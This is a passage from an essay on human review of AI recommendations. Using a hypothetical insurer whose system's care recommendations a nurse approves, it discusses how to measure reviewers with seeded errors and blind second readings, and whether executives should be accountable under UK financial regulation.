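Under the formula, a question can have little value even when the AI's error on it is large. Suppose the insurer's system rates every patient's pain two points too low. Anyone can correct this by adding two points, so *V* is zero and the nurse's rating adds nothing. Suppose the system also gives nearly everyone the same score for support at home, although nurses' ratings of it vary a lot. If *V* is 4 and β is 0.5, asking about support at home is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. Even if the nurse's pain ratings differed slightly from the corrected scores, with *V* at 0.1 and β at 1, asking about pain would be worth only 0.1, so the nurse should ask about support at home.

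Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and predicted the average score reviewers gave each paper. With AI assessments of all ten aspects and human judgements of only three, the average error was within 0.013 of the error with human judgements of all ten. Choosing the most important aspects, or those on which people and the AI disagreed most, worked substantially worse.

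However, no reviewer did less work in this study. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract judgements on the ten aspects from existing reviews, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the results look better than they would in practice. A reviewer asked about only three aspects might skim the paper and judge those three less well. The method also aims to predict what reviewers would say, which is useful only if the reviewers are right.

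For these papers, the rule chose the same three aspects every time, so it produced a short checklist. A similar checklist for the nurse, perhaps with questions about stairs and who is at home, would take little effort to test, but it wouldn't help with a danger that nobody had thought to include.

### How to measure a reviewer

An organisation that has made these changes still needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors. Many organisations would start with the override rate, because their software already records it. Suppose four nurses each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

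| Nurse | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 77 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The override rate alone does not show how good a nurse is. Nurses A, B and C all override 3% of recommendations. A removes most of the errors, B leaves the total unchanged, and C, who picks files at random, on average increases it greatly. D overrides more than twice as often as A and ends up with the same number of errors, all of them caused by D's own overrides.

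The FSB recommends tracking overrides and analysing the patterns. For AI agents, it proposes investigating people who approve everything and people whose overrides suggest the agent is badly misaligned. Both patterns justify a closer look, but the insurer needs other measures to find out what is causing them.

One method is to *seed* the queue with known errors. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The insurer could insert old files with wrong recommendations and block any letters that result. It would also have to insert files with correct recommendations, or a nurse who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

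A few seeded errors give only a rough estimate of a nurse's catch rate. If a nurse catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 60 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. The insurer should therefore be slow to rank individual nurses, though it could soon learn how they do as a group. More seriously, an insurer can seed only the kinds of error it knows about. If nobody has noticed the problem with patients who live alone, the test won't include it, and nurses could do well on the test while continuing to miss that problem.

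Blind second readings can reveal unfamiliar errors. A second nurse assesses a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the first nurse's decision. The sample has to include files on which the first nurse agreed with the system, since any errors the first nurse missed are in those files. When the two nurses disagree, a panel can investigate, because the second nurse may be wrong.

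The overlap between the two readings also gives an estimate of how many errors both nurses missed. Suppose the panel confirms 20 system errors that the first nurse caught and 15 that the second caught, including 10 that both caught. The second nurse caught half of the first nurse's 20, so a reasonable guess is that her 15 are half of all the errors, which would make about 30 in total. Together the nurses found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both nurses tend to miss the same difficult cases, as they would if the file never mentions stairs.

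The insurer can tell whether the decisions were good for patients only by looking at outcomes. Since nobody can see how an approved patient would have managed without the extra care, the insurer could randomly approve a small share of the claims it would otherwise deny, then compare injuries between those patients and the ones whose claims it still denies. It would pay some extra clinic fees, but no patient would lose care. This comparison would also come closest to measuring what Gaube and colleagues mean by effectiveness.

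### The case for making an executive responsible

The nurse can't order blind second readings, pay for random approvals, or slow the queue when the results are bad. The executive who chose the tool can. Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

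Both institutions returned to the subject in June. The FSB's consultation report states that even when machines do most of the monitoring, financial institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic" (quoted by Seers, 2026, for Reuters). She added that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" (quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon).

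Breeden was concerned with agents that act by themselves, in areas such as payments and trading, where a person may be too slow to approve each step. That argument doesn't apply directly to the insurer, whose system waits for the nurse. The better argument for making an executive responsible there is that the executive controls the conditions of the review. An example in the FSB's report shows how much that control can matter. A large bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business after finding that it did not consistently outperform the existing one. No one reviewing the model's outputs one at a time could have made that decision.

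Britain already has a legal model for this in the Senior Managers Regime. The regime assigns regulated activities in financial firms to named individuals, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. An executive would have to show what they had done to prevent wrong recommendations, but would not have to answer for every one. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

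The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, examined how well this regime would cope with AI. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy, listed in Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026):

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Operator | AI assists when asked |
| Collaborator | A person and AI plan and act together |
| Consultant | AI leads and a person gives guidance |
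| Approver | AI prepares the work and a person signs off on key steps |
| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and a person monitors |

TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* (2026) reports the review's assessment that the regime is robust for the first three levels, but that opacity grows as firms delegate more to AI. The insurer's nurse is an approver, so a human signature on each case does not by itself keep a firm within those three levels.

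### Whether an executive would have real control

Critics of this approach can reply that an executive's responsibility may be as nominal as the nurse's. An executive who approves the system after reading a vendor's five-page summary is in much the same position as a nurse who signs after reading the AI's recommendation. The executive has more power than the nurse but may know even less, and will probably never meet a patient who fell.

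HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry think it unfair to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand, and that the FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect them to have some understanding. The FCA has the better argument, provided it doesn't expect executives to understand how a model works internally. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants doubted anyone could keep validating complex models by understanding their internal workings. But an executive can understand that a system is wrong six times as often for patients who live alone as overall, and can decide not to use it for those patients.

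The law is less clear about what senior managers must do. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, what "reasonable steps" means when they use AI is an open question. The FCA has since published findings on good practice, but the lawyer David Rundle, quoted in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Managers who don't know what counts as reasonable may collect policies and certificates that would look good in an investigation, whether or not these make the system safer.

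Responsibility can also spread out again among senior managers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that many of them could have duties related to AI when a financial firm uses it widely. At the insurer, one might be responsible for claims, another for technology and a third for complaints, and each could assume that another had tested the system on patients who live alone. Regulators also plan to reduce the number of roles that need enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). Fewer checks on appointments need not weaken managers' duties, but firms would have to make sure somebody remained clearly responsible for each tool.

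A bigger worry is that an executive may earn a bonus for the money saved by denying claims, while the nurse gains nothing from a denial. An executive with full control and a reason to deny valid claims could be worse for patients than one with no control. So the people who test the system and measure the reviewers should not report only to the executive who adopted it. The FSB similarly recommends that staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped design it.

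The insurer can check an executive's control much as it checks the nurse's. It can ask what test results the executive saw before adopting the system, whether they receive the results of seeded errors and blind readings, whether they have ever delayed or restricted a tool, and who can question them about it. If the executive has seen only the savings, their name on the approval is little better evidence of control than the nurse's name on the denial.

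Even if the executive were responsible for the tool, the quota and the quality of the evidence, the insurer would still need the nurse to find out which patients live alone. If the insurer has given the nurse time to phone patients and the power to act on their answers, it is fair to hold the nurse responsible for asking.
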